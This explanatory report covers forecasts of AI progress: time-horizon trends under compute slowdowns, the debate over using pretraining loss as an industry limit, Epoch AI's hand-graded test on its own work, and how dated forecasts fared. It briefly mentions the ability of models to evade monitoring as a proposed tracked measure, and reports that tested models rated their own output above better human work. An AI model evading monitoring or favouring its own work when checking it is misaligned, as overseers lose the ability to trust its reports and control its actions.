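METR's curve has dates on its horizontal axis. To say what happens when the supply of compute changes, a forecaster has to add an assumption about what drives the trend. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that growth in the horizon stays proportional to growth in compute:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

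If compute has doubled every six months while the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, slowing compute to one doubling a year would make the horizon double every 7.2 months. Starting from 27 hours, models would reach a working month (about 167 hours) after 19 months instead of 9.5, and a working year (2,000 hours) after 45 months instead of 22. The delay grows with the length of the task, and the same is true when the paper applies OpenAI's projections of its computing budget up to 2030.

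The formula gives algorithmic progress no independent role, so it exaggerates the delay if researchers can keep finding better methods without more compute.

A developer's total compute may predict its models' abilities better than the compute used in a single training run. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. GPT-4.5 had already used more than that by February 2025, yet horizons have risen steeply since then, so Anthropic must have got much more from each operation. Its total compute, which includes experiments, also grew quickly.

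### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers measure progress by perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.1, as if the model were choosing between about two equally likely tokens. Pachocki wants companies to agree not to cross limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

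Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, and adding, "I don't know what those capabilities will be." OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 raises the typical probability of the correct token from 47% to 50%. That takes about five months at the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, and would take three years at the earlier rate. Loss can therefore indicate roughly when to expect new capabilities, but not which ones.

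Loss figures are hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models cut text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 250. If one cuts the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 320, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.78. That gap is nearly as large as all of OpenAI's published progress from GPT-3.5 to the model that solved open problems. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this problem, but each company also tests on its own private code, as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes.

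Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December by publishing Anthropic's own losses. Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to using it as a limit because it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, and because developers can shift it by changing how they train or test. Kaplan also thinks a limit would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, and that this may be more dangerous.

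oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's article that support the first objection. They compare the pretraining losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but only the third-highest ability, and three Claude Sonnet models with almost identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140. These results count against Pachocki's premise that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of text, at least for 2024 and 2025. They don't contradict the finding that pretrained models with equal losses have equal abilities, because the differences in ability arose in training after pretraining.

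Loss still has an advantage over training compute as a measure. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase argues that much of the recent acceleration came from using compute more efficiently. Those gains lower the loss, but a limit on FLOP would miss them. Kaplan proposes tracking several measures together, including overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This combination would be harder to game, but nobody has a scaling law for the last two.

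### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied for first place in November 2026 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch gave these and four other models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard for Epoch's employees on any task. Fable averaged 82% of that standard and Astra only 65%, despite their near tie on the index.

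Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a company could not simply have them check their own work.

One small organisation's tasks cannot represent the whole economy, and 82% of an expert's standard is a remarkable result for a machine. But the test shows that an index can rank models correctly against older ones and still be a poor guide to how close they are to replacing an employee.

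In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found a similar gap in data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the horizons that forecasters infer from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because the companies define tasks and success in their own ways. If horizons on real work grew as fast as those on METR's tasks, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of about 18 months. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the forecasts between June and October, so the delay may be longer.

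### Dated forecasts and what happened

Several forecasts of benchmark performance have now reached their dates:

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, score on SWE-bench by mid-2025 | 85% | About 75% | Too fast |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, 80% horizon at the end of 2025 | 4 hours | About 1 hour | Too fast |
| METR's seven-month doubling, extended from March 2025 to November 2026 | 7 hours | Up to 27 hours | Too slow |
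| Epoch AI's index, extended at its 2022–2023 pace | Steady growth | Nearly twice as fast | Too slow |

AI 2027 is a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI soon automates its own development. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real software bugs. Commenters in tdo's thread noted that the best score was about 64% when the scenario came out, so scores rose by roughly half as much as predicted. The one-hour outcome in the second row is an estimate that assumes the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was the same for Claude Opus 4.5 as for GPT-5.

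The forecasts of slow progress extended a long, steady trend. Cotra, by then at METR, also revised her 2026 predictions upwards after only a month because software agents were improving faster than she had expected, according to *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*. Meanwhile, the longest measured horizon had risen from about 5 hours to 12 in ten weeks.

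Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Older models had gained ability mainly through pretraining, so their scores gave forecasters little evidence of how much this new kind of training would add. AI 2027 correctly predicted that progress would speed up, but it had no measured curve from which to estimate by how much.
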